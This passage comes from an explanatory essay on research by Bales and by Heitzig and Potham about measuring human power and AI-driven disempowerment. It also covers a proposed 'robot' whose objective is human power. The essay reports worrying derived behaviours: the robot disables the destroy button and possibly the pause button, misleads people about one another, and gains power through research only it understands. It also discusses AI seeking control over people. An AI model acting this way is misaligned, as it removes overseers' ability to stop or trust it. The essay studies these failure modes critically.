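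The argument therefore needs a further step, and Bales considers two. One is that AI systems might seek control over people in order to use their labour or stop them interfering. This requires systems capable enough to gain control, but not so capable that they have no use for human labour and people cannot interfere with them. This step is also most plausible if AI systems would gain more by force than by trade, which is far from certain because people could fight back with the help of other AI systems. The other is that AI systems might harm people while acquiring or using power to do things, for example by taking scarce resources or making the world less habitable. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

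The formal measures capture incapacitation best because they can be applied to people's own options. But by these measures, someone who lost their home but could choose between a thousand new shades of paint might appear to have gained power. A measure has to give more weight to the options people need for a good life, and this requires judging what people value.

Abolishing the vote would barely lower any individual's power score, although the voters together decide the result. If a million and one people each vote by coin toss, the chance that a given vote decides a referendum is about 0.08%. Measuring the loss would require treating the voters as a single agent and asking what they could bring about by acting together. Heitzig and Potham mention a collective version of their measure but don't develop it.

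Domination is the hardest to capture. If a master grants a slave's every request and the master's behaviour is held fixed, the slave has as many options as a free person, just as everyone at the pizza table has absolute power. To detect the difference, one must also ask what the slave could still do if the master changed his mind. Even that wouldn't show whether the master's power is legitimate. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because the coach decides how the team trains and who plays where with the players' consent and for their benefit.

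### An AI that protects people's power

Heitzig and Potham propose making human power the objective of an AI system, which they call a robot. They start from each person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, measured in bits, and combine the scores of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ (Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ × I_h)),

where I_h is person h's power and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot objects to inequality. They derive this from several conditions, including that everyone counts alike, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing. The table shows P for two people when ξ is 1.

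| Power of the two people | P |
|---|---|
| 2 bits, 2 bits | 1 |
| 1 bit, 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 0 bits, 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 1 bit, 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits, 10 bits | −0.001 |

The first three rows have the same total power, and P is highest when both people have equal shares. The last two rows show a stronger kind of protection. A person with 1 bit has one yes-or-no choice left, and if the robot takes it away, no gain to the other person can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham chose a ξ of 1 for this reason in the 2025 version of the work.

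But that protection fails when there are more people. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. With ξ at 1, the robot would take away one person's last choice if this raised each of the other two from two options to more than four (above 2 bits). Heitzig and Potham show that gains to k other people with 1 bit each can never compensate for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. They acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but with ξ at 1 it is quite weak in a large population.

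They combine power across time and uncertain futures in a similar way, so periods or risks of very low power can count heavily. The robot then favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring one, in case the measure misses something important that fully maximising it would damage.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of robot behaviour from simple models, such as sometimes asking for confirmation before obeying. Suppose someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time, makes mistakes at the same rate when confirming, and values a result 1% less for each step it takes. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, capability rises to 0.964, because the robot carries out a wrong order only if the person makes the same mistake twice.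 A second confirmation would lower capability to 0.958 because of the added delay.

The robot also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It usually divides resources equally, unless one person would get sharply increasing returns from extra resources.

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot's objective was the person's power to reach any open square, and it didn't know which square the person wanted. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. This shows that a robot can be useful without knowing someone's goal, at least in a simple case. The simulation had only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot trades one person's power against another's.

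Some of the derived behaviour is worrying. In a model where a person can pause or destroy the robot, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its help adds to the person's power and destroying it would end that help permanently. If it judges its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too, leaving the person unable to stop it.

The robot might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. Errors in its model of the world could make it overestimate people's power. A measure that ignored how people behave would also miss the swapped wires described earlier, which leave all the options in place but stop people using them.

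Domination is a further problem because the robot calculates human power using its own expected behaviour. A robot that could take everything away from people but isn't going to will therefore rate them as powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy: make the robot assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or working against human power. Suppose one arrangement gives a person 3 bits of power with the robot's help but 0 if it turns hostile, while another gives 2 bits either way. In a one-step version with all the exponents for inequality and risk set to 1, the robot prefers the safer arrangement only if it assigns a probability above one in seven to turning hostile. A small assumed probability would therefore not be enough unless the robot was more averse to risk.

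### Whether options are the right thing to protect

The best reason to protect people's options, and not just their present wants, is that a machine could satisfy wants by changing them. A machine that taught people to be content with very little would succeed on a goal-relative measure, as the slave's master did, but would fail if it had to preserve people's ability to pursue other goals. Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify those goals from behaviour. People who keep their options can also correct mistakes, including the machine's.

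People often have good reasons to give up options, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban him. A measure that assumes he always follows his best plan counts the ban as a loss of power. Heitzig and Potham's measure might count it as a gain, but only if its model of his behaviour correctly predicts that he would otherwise lose his money. Options can also include ways to harm or control other people. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be reluctant to provide the means of harm, but they haven't studied how people influence one another's power.

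These problems are more serious if raising human power is a machine's only objective, because it then has an incentive to raise the score by adding options nobody wants. Designers could instead use the measure to limit what a machine may do while it pursues other tasks. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may sometimes be impossible.

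Even then, a machine could offset a real loss with worthless gains, as when Omar lost a plot and got seed for three new crops. A rule based on inclusion would prevent this by forbidding the machine to remove any option from anyone, but almost everything a machine does closes off some option for somebody. A workable rule would have to specify which losses matter, and losing a home or a vote should matter more than losing the choice of one shade of paint.
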